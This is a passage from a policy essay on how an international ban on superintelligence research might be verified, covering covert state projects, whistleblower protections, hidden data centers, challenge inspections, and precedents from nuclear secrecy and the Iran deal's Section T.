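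It would also want the evidence. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The British Parliament has so far been unable to see that information. In a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the company had declined to give his House of Commons committee the full report. He asked again for a confidential copy, by December 11.

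A company that is reluctant to show this material to a committee in a friendly country would probably be even less willing to show it to Chinese inspectors. A working ban would weaken the commercial reason for secrecy, since competitors could not legally use what they learned. But the security reason would remain, because the same information could help a government with a secret project. The openness that proves a state's compliance may also make that state less secure, a general problem that Harack and colleagues call the transparency–security tradeoff.

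As a possible solution, the November draft says sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This might make the agreement acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, but their data centers are where a rival would most suspect a secret project, and there is not yet any automated monitoring that both governments could trust there.

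## How could a hidden project be found?

Inspecting declared laboratories would not reveal a project that a government had kept secret. A government that wanted to keep working on superintelligence would leave its project off the list, so rivals would have to spot it from outside or hear about it from someone who worked there.

### Who might be hiding

Scher considers three possible violators. A government might run a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with good security and perhaps its own data centers. An established company that inspectors already know, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, might break the rules. A rogue academic or small group might continue the research with few resources, perhaps out of conviction. Scher expects such a group to progress slowly unless it finds a new approach to AI.

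| Violator | Who would look for it | Tools that could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret state project | Rival governments | Foreign intelligence, whistleblowers, challenge inspections | The local police work for the violator |
| Established company | Its own government and resident inspectors | Auditors, code review, whistleblowers | A few employees may work outside company systems |
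| Rogue researchers | Police in their own country | Search warrants, sting operations, monitoring of publications and chip rentals | Few people and few chips leave few traces |

Police have a fair chance of catching rogue researchers because the government wants them caught. Officers could pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as people with chips to rent. Some violators would expose themselves by publishing their results or organizing events. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches open scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. Researchers also tend to write down their ideas and experiments, so a search of their files could turn up good evidence. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve warrants for such searches.

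A state project is much harder to find, because the government that would normally send the police is the one hiding it.

### Whistleblowers

Scher puts whistleblowers first among his tools against covert projects. Someone inside might be afraid of superintelligence too, and Article X of MIRI's November draft is meant to make it safer for that person to speak. It would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report a suspected violation in good faith. Governments would have to stop anyone from firing, threatening or imprisoning them for it, and non-disclosure agreements would not bind them. They could report anonymously. Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and help in getting out.

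Including families matters because a government can punish an exile through relatives who stayed behind. The United States has made similar offers before. Scher and colleagues cite a 1949 law that let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states.

Paying whistleblowers might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher reports that these rewards have totaled more than $2 billion since 2010. But a secret state project would pay no fine for the whistleblower to share, so a treaty would need a separate fund. The November draft promises no payments. Its drafters worry that governments would see such rewards as paying citizens to defect.

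*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds two practical suggestions. Employees could confidentially see some of their employer's declarations, which would help them recognize false ones. Inspectors could also meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for managers to keep a potential whistleblower away from them. If every employee had such meetings, attending one would not arouse suspicion.

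The November draft requires the coalition's technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A report about a secret Chinese project would therefore go to Beijing, where officials might work out from the details who wrote it. A Chinese researcher would probably be safer going directly to the American government, and the draft also protects people who do that. Retaliation against a whistleblower would count as a violation, but the Executive Council, which includes China, would have to agree that it had happened. An American whistleblower would face the same problem with Washington.

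Leaders could make reporting easier by saying publicly that joining a covert project is a serious offense, even on a superior's orders. Scher cites a precedent from 1973, when the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, issued a directive ordering all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A leader running a secret project could say the same thing, but the statement would still give some of the project's staff a reason to doubt their orders.

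### Intelligence gathering

Intelligence agencies would watch the people and organizations most able to do restricted research. They could intercept communications, follow payments for chips or staff, and recruit sources among researchers and their acquaintances. They would also have to look for projects that nobody suspects yet. Scher compares this to past searches for secret weapons programs, though AI research leaves fewer physical traces.

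Under the November draft, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using their existing agencies, and the international body would have no spies of its own. Each country would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other national technical means, or deliberately hide things from them. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies instead of discovering them itself. They also think smaller countries could rely on the rivalry, trusting the United States and China to check on each other out of self-interest.

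AI may make spying both easier and harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and may weaken the security of electronic communications, but will also flood the world with disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will become more important. Recruiting them may become more dangerous, since counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate.

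An agency that learns of a hidden project may be unable to show how it knows without exposing its source. The accused government can then deny the project, and other countries have to decide whom to believe. Interviews and inspections could produce evidence that a government can share.

### Interviews and lie detection

Under the November draft, the United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research or now work on something close to it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a similar right to question staff at the facilities they visit. Members of a secret project could agree on a story beforehand, but Baker and colleagues think they might struggle to tell it convincingly. Inspectors could protect other secrets by keeping to a narrow list of agreed questions.

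The draft lets the researcher's home country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This protects the researcher from foreign interviewers, but few people would reveal a state secret with an official from their own government listening.

Scher suggests research into better lie detection, which would make interviews and even leaders' public statements more credible. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could abuse the technology. Existing lie detection is poor. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the polygraph's value for security screening and called the evidence "scanty and scientifically weak". The CIA and the National Security Agency require the test for all their personnel anyway. Scher thinks even an unreliable signal could be a reason to investigate further.

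The trouble is how many investigations it would start. Suppose that inspectors screen 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 are violators. The screen catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. (All these figures are illustrative.)

| | Violators | Innocent researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 999 |
| Cleared | 4 | 18,981 |

The screen is right about 95% of the time, but only one in 63 of the people it flags is guilty. Innocent researchers outnumber violators by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are violators.

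Inspectors could demand stronger evidence of lying before they flag anyone. If test scores follow a bell curve among both innocent people and violators, a cutoff that wrongly flags only 20 innocent people would catch five or six of the 20 violators. The National Research Council describes the same dilemma for government employees. Officials who want a better chance of catching a threat may have to stall or end the careers of many loyal employees, or pay for a long investigation of everyone who fails.

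If a second test's errors were independent of the first's, it would reduce the 1,015 flagged people to about 63, of whom 13 would be guilty. But someone who looks guilty once because of nerves will probably be nervous again, and someone who lies well may pass both times.

Inspectors don't need to catch every violator to find a project, though. If all 20 violators work on one team, the screen should flag about 16 of them, compared with about one person on an honest team of 20. Inspectors would easily notice such a cluster if they knew who worked with whom. But they presumably wouldn't have a hidden project's staff list, and its members would appear in the records as retired or employed elsewhere.

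This is one reason to track researchers' employment, which the November draft also proposes. One researcher leaving the field would be unremarkable, but several former colleagues moving to the same obscure institute might justify a visit. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A similar program could pay AI researchers to do permitted work, which would also make them easier to track. Tracking would miss people who had never worked on AI before joining the project, and a government could falsify its citizens' employment records.

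### Challenge inspections

Under the November draft, any member can request a challenge inspection of a particular site if it has credible information, for example from intelligence or a whistleblower. If the Executive Council agrees, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the agreement. A country doesn't have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

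The procedure is quick once the Council has agreed, but it needs a consensus, and nothing in the draft stops a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory. If American intelligence found a suspicious building near Chengdu and the United States asked for an inspection, China could block it by voting no. The United States could block an inspection in Virginia in the same way. The rule works against countries outside the Council, which have no veto, but the two countries most likely to run a secret project could both block inspections of their own territory.

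A veto would still make the other side more suspicious, and perhaps more willing to use the sanctions or force that the draft permits. But an innocent government might also refuse an inspection to protect a military secret, so a refusal is weak evidence of a hidden project. A government that couldn't get an inspection might have to choose between living with its suspicion and escalating to force.

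Drafters could copy a better rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. MIRI's Council would have only two members, so if the United States requested an inspection in China, nobody could vote and the inspection would go ahead. The annual limit would then be the main protection against harassment. Neither government seems likely to accept this, which may be why the draft requires consensus.

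Even without a veto, inspectors would need good information about where to go. If a country had 500 buildings that could plausibly hold a hidden cluster, visiting them all at 20 a year would take 25 years. Nobody could empty a large data center during a one-day notice period while foreign officials searched the trucks, but research records are much easier to get rid of.

### Secret data centers

Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge. A hidden project could use one to test ideas and to run AI models that generate new ideas and write the code. Inspectors visiting laboratories would see neither activity.

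Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how large a data center has to be before outsiders can find it. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with human extinction. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Using satellite images, an automated classifier by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

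A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel. One with 100 has no distinctive outward sign and uses about as much electricity as any of millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude, much as MIRI's drafters did, that outsiders can mostly find data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. If someone is, they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. One reason for caution is that, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), a state might be able to covertly generate the roughly 130 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need.

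The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But much smaller clusters could break the agreement. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100s at full speed would pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in less than twelve days, and 100 would need about four months.

Investigators could also use sales records to trace the chips a hidden project would need. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would set a rough upper limit on the size of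 a hidden cluster, but the limit would be a hundred times the size of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Smaller data centers are hard to find even for researchers who only want to map them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI has said that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. These are mostly ordinary commercial buildings in the United States, where permits are public and nobody is working against the researchers.

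Parts of the search should get easier after an agreement begins. If inspectors track every new chip from the factory onward, a secret project can use only chips made earlier, and AI chips typically last only a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore see the search for hidden chips mainly as a task for the start of an agreement. Delaying the agreement makes that task larger. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them as they recognized what was at stake.

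### Large projects and small ones

People who work on a hidden project might reveal it, and frontier AI projects have so far involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Neither list includes the people who built the data centers or supplied the parts. Hiding a project takes even more people. For example, a government that wants a data center in an unusual place needs engineers who know how to build it there. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined intelligence community would notice most large efforts.

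AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes an even more confident case for inspectors who work alongside the staff of laboratories and data centers. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to taking off from an airport without the air-traffic controller noticing. This is persuasive for sites that have inspectors, but a secret project would be located somewhere else.

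A government could also keep the project small, choosing a few people for their loyalty and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues list this as a weakness of every method that depends on people talking. They rate the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as unclear. MIRI's drafters, however, rate whistleblower programs as very useful for international verification, even when a cluster has only 16 chips. Neither group has data on how often members of secret AI projects come forward, because no such projects are known.

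If AI agents replace some of the researchers, even fewer people could report a hidden project, but Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train the agents to refuse forbidden work and report it. Someone could remove that training, but they would then be another potential whistleblower. Relying on this would be unwise while developers still struggle to control how their models behave.

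A small project might also produce nothing visible until it succeeded. A better training method can stay on a few computers, whereas a secret weapons program eventually has to test a weapon. Baker and colleagues warn that the economic, scientific or military effects of a forbidden AI might become evident only after it had caused harm or given its owner an unfair advantage. If the owner used the AI only for more AI research, outsiders might see no effects for some time.

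The size of the project therefore determines how much a government can learn from finding nothing. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that American officials initially see a 20% chance that China has a secret project. If their methods would find a large project with 50% probability each year, three years without a discovery should reduce their estimate to about 3%. If they fear a small project and have only a 5% chance of finding it each year, the same three years should reduce their estimate only to about 18%. They would be nearly as worried as when they signed, and Chinese officials could make the same calculation about a secret American project.

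## What does nuclear secrecy show?

A hidden AI project would need fewer people and chips if it could use other people's discoveries. Governments that banned AI research might therefore try to control knowledge as well as search for violators. The main precedent is the American effort to control knowledge about nuclear weapons. A few physicists started that effort before any law required it.

### The physicists' silence

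Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and within months many physicists realized that a bomb might be possible. Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, describes how one of them, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, tried to keep Nazi Germany from using new research on fission. In February 1939 he began urging colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish theirs. His first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the French group and partly because the Americans disagreed among themselves.

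Scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it first, so those who kept quiet could lose credit for the best result of their careers. Physicists got around this by submitting papers as usual and having the journal record the date but delay publication. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that reviewed fission papers on these terms and sent the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. The government had no part in it. An admiral had told the physicists that spring to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary.

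The most important paper the Americans withheld was probably about graphite. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them, and American measurements showed that graphite would do this very well. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. If the Americans had published, the Germans would probably have found their mistake.

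It is less clear that better graphite data would have given Germany a bomb. Germany decided around October 1941 not to attempt a full-scale bomb project, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. With better data, the Germans might have decided differently, or they might have built a reactor but still no bomb.

Withholding papers also failed to hide the work completely. Louis Turner at Princeton withheld a paper on making plutonium, but soon afterwards a journal published a report from Berkeley that contained a clue to the same idea, and the British embassy protested. A Soviet physicist noticed that American journals had almost stopped printing articles on the atomic nucleus and concluded that the work had become secret. A sudden drop in AI publications could alert a rival in the same way.

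### Secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb program from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created a legal category called Restricted Data. The category covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), and on using that material to generate power.

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only "related technical information". Congress could not find a workable line between the two, so the final version covered both and let the Atomic Energy Commission release whatever it considered safe. MIRI's drafters faced the same difficulty with AI research. The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* takes roughly the same approach as the Act. It restricts research broadly and lets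 officials narrow the restriction later.

Ordinary classified information becomes secret when an official decides it should be. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever creates it, and the government's only decision is whether to release it. Suppose a physicist with no government connection uses library books to work out a new way to enrich uranium. The Atomic Energy Act does not forbid her to make the discovery, but it forbids her to tell anyone who lacks authorization. In principle, she could lose the right to keep her own notes because she has no security clearance.

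In practice, somebody has to notice the discovery first. Under rules from 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can determine that privately created information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. They first used this power in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

Before that, officials mostly got what they wanted by asking. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, and all four complied.

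The centrifuge case comes closest to a research ban, because the companies stopped both doing the work and talking about it. But the government continued its own centrifuge research.

### Why Congress let industry in

The 1946 Act was based on the assumption that helping another country build reactors would help it build bombs. By 1954 American companies wanted to build nuclear power plants, and President Eisenhower had promised to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the rule that nuclear information is secret from the moment it is created, but made the information easier to release. The AEC could previously publish only what would not harm national security. Now it could publish anything that posed no "undue risk", and it had to keep reviewing its secrets for any it could release.

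From 1955, companies could also apply for permits to use Restricted Data in civilian work. The AEC decided what to release, a power that now belongs to the Department of Energy. The AEC needed the Defense Department's agreement to release information mainly about the military use of weapons, and the President settled disputes.

Quist writes that material declassified between 1955 and 1978 sometimes gave other countries more help toward a bomb than officials had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to concern about these releases. Because officials could not make declassified Restricted Data secret again, Congress created weaker controls in 1981 for some of the released information.

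### What spies could not carry away

Secrecy failed against the Soviet Union almost from the beginning. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet intelligence knew about the Western research by September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before its first test.

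Stalin gave top priority to copying the American bomb, but Soviet designers still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The delay was partly due to the huge effort of producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute another part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. Even the parts of the design that the spy Klaus Fuchs had described took work to reproduce. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), notes that Soviet glues, washers and solder differed from American ones, so the designers had to measure their properties from scratch.

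The Americans had also underestimated the practical work. The first plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff less than three years later.

Later programs had similar trouble:

| Program | What it started with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | Took longer than the original American project |
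| Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory | All of Los Alamos's written secrets | Its first two test devices failed |
| Pakistan | According to news reports, Chinese blueprints and enough uranium for two bombs | Apparently little gain in speed |

One Livermore device was so weak that it left its test tower standing. But the lab's designers were deliberately trying new materials and techniques, so such failures don't prove that the written secrets were useless.

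Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons program but will make it slower and more expensive. MacKenzie goes further and suggests that people could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the skills might die out, and a country that wanted them back would have to repeat much of the original work.

### The Nth Country Experiment

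In the 1960s the American government tested whether outsiders could design a nuclear bomb without its secrets. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one from public sources. Neither had worked on nuclear weapons. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Frank's *Briefing on the Nth Country Experiment* explains that they were playing the part of a small country that wanted ten to twenty weapons.

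The laboratory took care not to give them hints. They could ask for calculations and technical support, but they communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's expression could reveal that they were on the right track. They needed security clearances because any design they produced would be secret as soon as it existed, even though everything they read was public.

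They chose a plutonium bomb of the more difficult type, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and finished the design in December 1966 after about three person-years of work. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that they did not learn whether it would have worked until after their final briefing. Frank, the weapons designer who ran the project, then told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The weapon would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or truck.

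Two of the laboratory's reviewers were less sure. According to the Nuclear Museum, they found that some of the physicists' results differed from the laboratory's own calculations. Censors have removed so much of their critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the errors were.

The experiment shows that secrecy could not keep three able people from learning roughly how to design a bomb, though Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because the laboratory hired selectively. The three never had to make the plutonium, machine it, or assemble anything. The design was cheap compared with a suitable reactor and processing plants, which their report estimated would cost $60 million in 1960s dollars, plus about $10 million a year to run, including salaries for several hundred people.

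### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1979 the US government went to court to protect the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, had written an article about how the bomb works for *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) says that he put it together by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, a co-inventor of the bomb.

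The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, even though Morland had no clearance and had stolen nothing. In March a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction that forbade the magazine to publish the article while the case continued. The injunction was a prior restraint, which American courts presume to be unconstitutional, and the magazine appealed.

By suing, the government had revealed that Morland was at least partly right. MacKenzie describes how the case made collecting information about the hydrogen bomb a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing essentially the same information as Morland's article. The government then dropped the case, the injunction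 ended, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

No higher court has decided whether the government can forbid people to publish Restricted Data that they worked out themselves. Quist knows of only one case in which the government sued a private party over publishing such data. So for nearly eighty years, the rule that reaches furthest into private research has depended mostly on voluntary compliance, and the one publisher that refused to comply eventually printed its article.

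The injunction delayed publication by about six months. There is no sign that any country built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, perhaps because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and a fission bomb needs fissile material.

### Secrecy or fissile material?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites this number, and the lack of any widely publicized report of a terrorist group with a nuclear bomb, as evidence that the Atomic Energy Act is a useful precedent. The paper acknowledges that the Act's effect may have been indirect.

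The evidence suggests that control of fissile material did more than secrecy to slow the spread of the bomb. The Nth Country physicists produced their design in three person-years, but their country would have needed hundreds of people and a reactor to make the plutonium. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of the bomb. MacKenzie, who emphasizes the importance of skill, also considered control of the material the most prominent barrier up to the 1990s. Iraq bought key equipment abroad but still had not solved the problem of producing fissile material when it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

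However, the two kinds of control overlap. Restricted Data includes methods of making fissile material, and a country that has to invent its own centrifuge will take longer to enrich uranium. Pakistan apparently avoided much of that work because the engineer A. Q. Khan had learned about enrichment through his job at the European company Urenco. Secrecy about enrichment therefore probably did more good than secrecy about bomb design, because enriching uranium is harder than designing a bomb.

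Alliances and treaties also persuaded many capable countries not to try to build nuclear weapons. Alex Wellerstein, author of *Restricted Data*, the standard history of American nuclear secrecy, says in his roundtable reply to reviewers that he finds it hard to separate the large-scale effects of secrecy from other historical forces. We have no similar world without secrecy to compare with ours. A reasonable guess is that secrecy slowed some programs by a few years, while the difficulty of getting fissile material kept many others from succeeding.

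This seems only partly encouraging for people who want to control AI mainly through chips. Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics that nobody can change, while better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given model needs. A government could tolerate losing many nuclear secrets as long as it kept control of the plutonium, but losing control of AI algorithms would gradually weaken its control of chips too.

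### Hiding research is different from stopping it

Classification is a poor model for a ban because it allows the state to continue the research. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, was secret and enormous. The Restricted Data rules then kept information about nuclear weapons secret while their development continued for decades. A country could likewise classify all its research on AI algorithms without slowing it. To a rival, this would look like the start of a secret project.

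Secrecy law would also hinder the mutual assurance that Scher and colleagues want their agreement to provide. The 1954 Act generally prohibited the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations until there were effective international safeguards against its destructive use. If AI algorithms had the same status, American officials could not explain a suspicious optimizer to a Chinese inspector without special authorization. An engineer who reported a forbidden project to a foreign government would commit a crime, even though MIRI's November draft is meant to protect such engineers.

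Officials can also keep secrets from their own legislature. According to Wellerstein, one purpose of nuclear secrecy was to keep Congress from learning about the Manhattan Project and shutting it down. The project divided its work so that most employees knew only what they needed for their own tasks. In a secret AI project, the same practice would leave fewer people who understood enough to report a violation.

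Dividing up the work can also slow the violator down. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that this division had kept American scientists from realizing in 1940 that they could produce enough light uranium for bombs. He thought the United States could otherwise have had the bomb before the invasion of Europe. Szilard was hardly neutral, since he had quarreled with the Army over secrecy, but Quist also thinks the secretiveness of two officials probably delayed the American effort significantly. A large covert AI project might lose time in the same way, though a team of twenty could share everything with one another.

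AI research would be harder to keep secret than nuclear physics, even if governments only wanted to hide it and not ban it. Szilard began his campaign for secrecy two months after the discovery of fission, when the field was small and a few journal editors could block the main way results spread. The transformer has been public since 2017, and millions of people know how to train a model. A secrecy law now could cover new methods and those that companies have kept private, but not most of the field.

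Commercial interest would work against secrecy in AI research from the start. Nuclear power was still a prospect when Congress passed the 1946 Act, and within eight years commercial interest had helped to loosen the Act's secrecy rules. AI is already an industry, and Mark and Scher cite private investment of more than $100 billion in 2024.

AI ideas are also much easier to test. Dobson and Selden could not build their bomb to see whether it worked, but the inventor of a new optimizer can try it on a small model the same day.

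Tacit knowledge might slow the spread of AI methods less than it slowed the spread of the bomb. Frontier training seems to require judgment that few people have. But a training program is software, so a stolen copy runs the same way on the same kind of chip, and nobody has to test materials as the Soviets had to test their solder. Products can also replace skills over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a technique for copying DNA that at first needed a technician with "golden hands" and now needs only a machine that any laboratory can buy. Free software libraries have done something similar for machine learning, and AI agents that can run experiments may take over more of the work that used to depend on experience. A long ban might still make some skills decay, as MacKenzie suggests for weapons design, but only if people had no access to AI systems that had those skills.

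### The case for using the precedent anyway

Mark and Scher know that classifying AI research would face serious constitutional objections, but they still consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable model. They mainly want to keep new methods from malicious actors and foreign rivals, so it doesn't matter for their purpose that the government would continue its own research. Like the nuclear rules, a classification scheme would cover research outside government, and scientists could publish their findings once officials declared them safe.

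Making knowledge secret from birth would also avoid the delay of writing new rules. Mark and Scher calculate how long an ordinary American agency needs to write an important one. The White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a rule before public comment and another 90 afterwards, and the comment period lasts between 30 and 180 days. Together, these steps could take almost a year, during which algorithms might become two or three times as efficient. If Congress defined the restricted category broadly enough, it would cover a new training method immediately, without a separate rule. But a category that broad would also cover a great deal of harmless science, as the 1946 Act did. Congress could also exempt the agency from some of the steps in writing a rule.

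Szilard and Breit may offer a more useful model than Congress. They persuaded competitive scientists to keep their results secret by letting them retain the credit. A treaty body could do the same for researchers who discover a forbidden training method, by recording the date and the author's name under seal and publishing the record if the ban ever ends. Researchers would then lose less by reporting a discovery. But this would help only with people willing to cooperate, and fear of Nazi Germany gave the physicists of 1940 a reason for secrecy that many AI researchers do not share.

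Classification could also help from the first day of a ban. Thousands of employees at companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek know training methods that their employers have never published. If the companies closed their research divisions, those people would look for other jobs, and their old employers would have less commercial reason to keep the methods secret. A law modeled on the Restricted Data rules could forbid the former employees to pass on what they know, including to a government that wanted to hire them for a hidden project. To be compatible with a treaty, the law would have to let inspectors from the rival state learn enough about the secret methods to recognize them, an exception that the nuclear laws did not originally include.

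## Has a ban on research ever been verified?

A few international agreements have forbidden a country to do certain weapons research at all, whereas nuclear secrecy let the American government continue its own. Inspectors have had success enforcing some of these agreements, mostly where the research needed special equipment or materials. They have never been able to show that a country's scientists had stopped doing calculations or writing software, although one agreement forbade it.

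### Section T of the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six major powers to restrict its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the deal concerned uranium and plutonium, but Section T of its first annex concerned the design of a bomb. In the text, which the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS) hosts as *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, Iran promised not to work on or use:

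- computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices
- systems suitable for a bomb that set off an explosive at many points at once
- high-speed cameras and flash X-ray equipment suitable for developing a bomb
- neutron sources driven by explosives

A commission of the parties could approve the detonation systems and the cameras for non-nuclear purposes, under monitoring. The ban on computer models had no such exception. That ban is the closest precedent for a ban on algorithmic research, because a physicist could break it alone at a desk, without uranium.

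The deal also restricted research on enriching uranium, and those restrictions were much easier to check. Iran had to submit a research plan, and the IAEA would confirm every year that the work matched it. For fifteen years all enrichment research had to take place at one site, Natanz, where inspectors could go every day if they asked. Section T did not include a research plan, a list of sites or a schedule of visits.

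### The dispute over checking it

Russia argued that the IAEA had no authority over Section T because the section never mentions the agency. The IAEA and the Western powers disagreed, but the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, admitted to Reuters that "our tools are limited" (interview reprinted by VietNamNet as *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*, 2017). He said Iran had promised declarations or access in other sections, but he could find no such promise in Section T.

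Jarrett Blanc, who had helped carry out the deal at the US State Department, defended the arrangement in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017). He pointed out that the deal and a Security Council resolution both made the IAEA responsible for verifying Iran's nuclear commitments, with no exception for Section T. The agency thought it could do 90 to 95% of the work under the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access. The remaining situations had not yet come up.

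Under the annex, if the IAEA was suspicious of a place that Iran had not declared, it would explain its concern and ask for clarification. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could request access, and the two sides had 14 days to agree on a solution. If they failed, the commission had seven days to advise what Iran should do, and Iran had three more days to do it. A decision needed the votes of only five of the commission's eight members, so the United States, the European Union and its three member states in the talks could outvote Iran, Russia and China. MIRI's draft requires consensus before a challenge inspection, which gives the accused state more protection than Iran had.

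The process could take 24 days, which is tolerable when inspectors are looking for uranium, because it leaves traces. *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) describes how the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at a warehouse in Turquzabad that Iran could not credibly explain. Someone who wiped a disk during those 24 days would leave no comparable trace.

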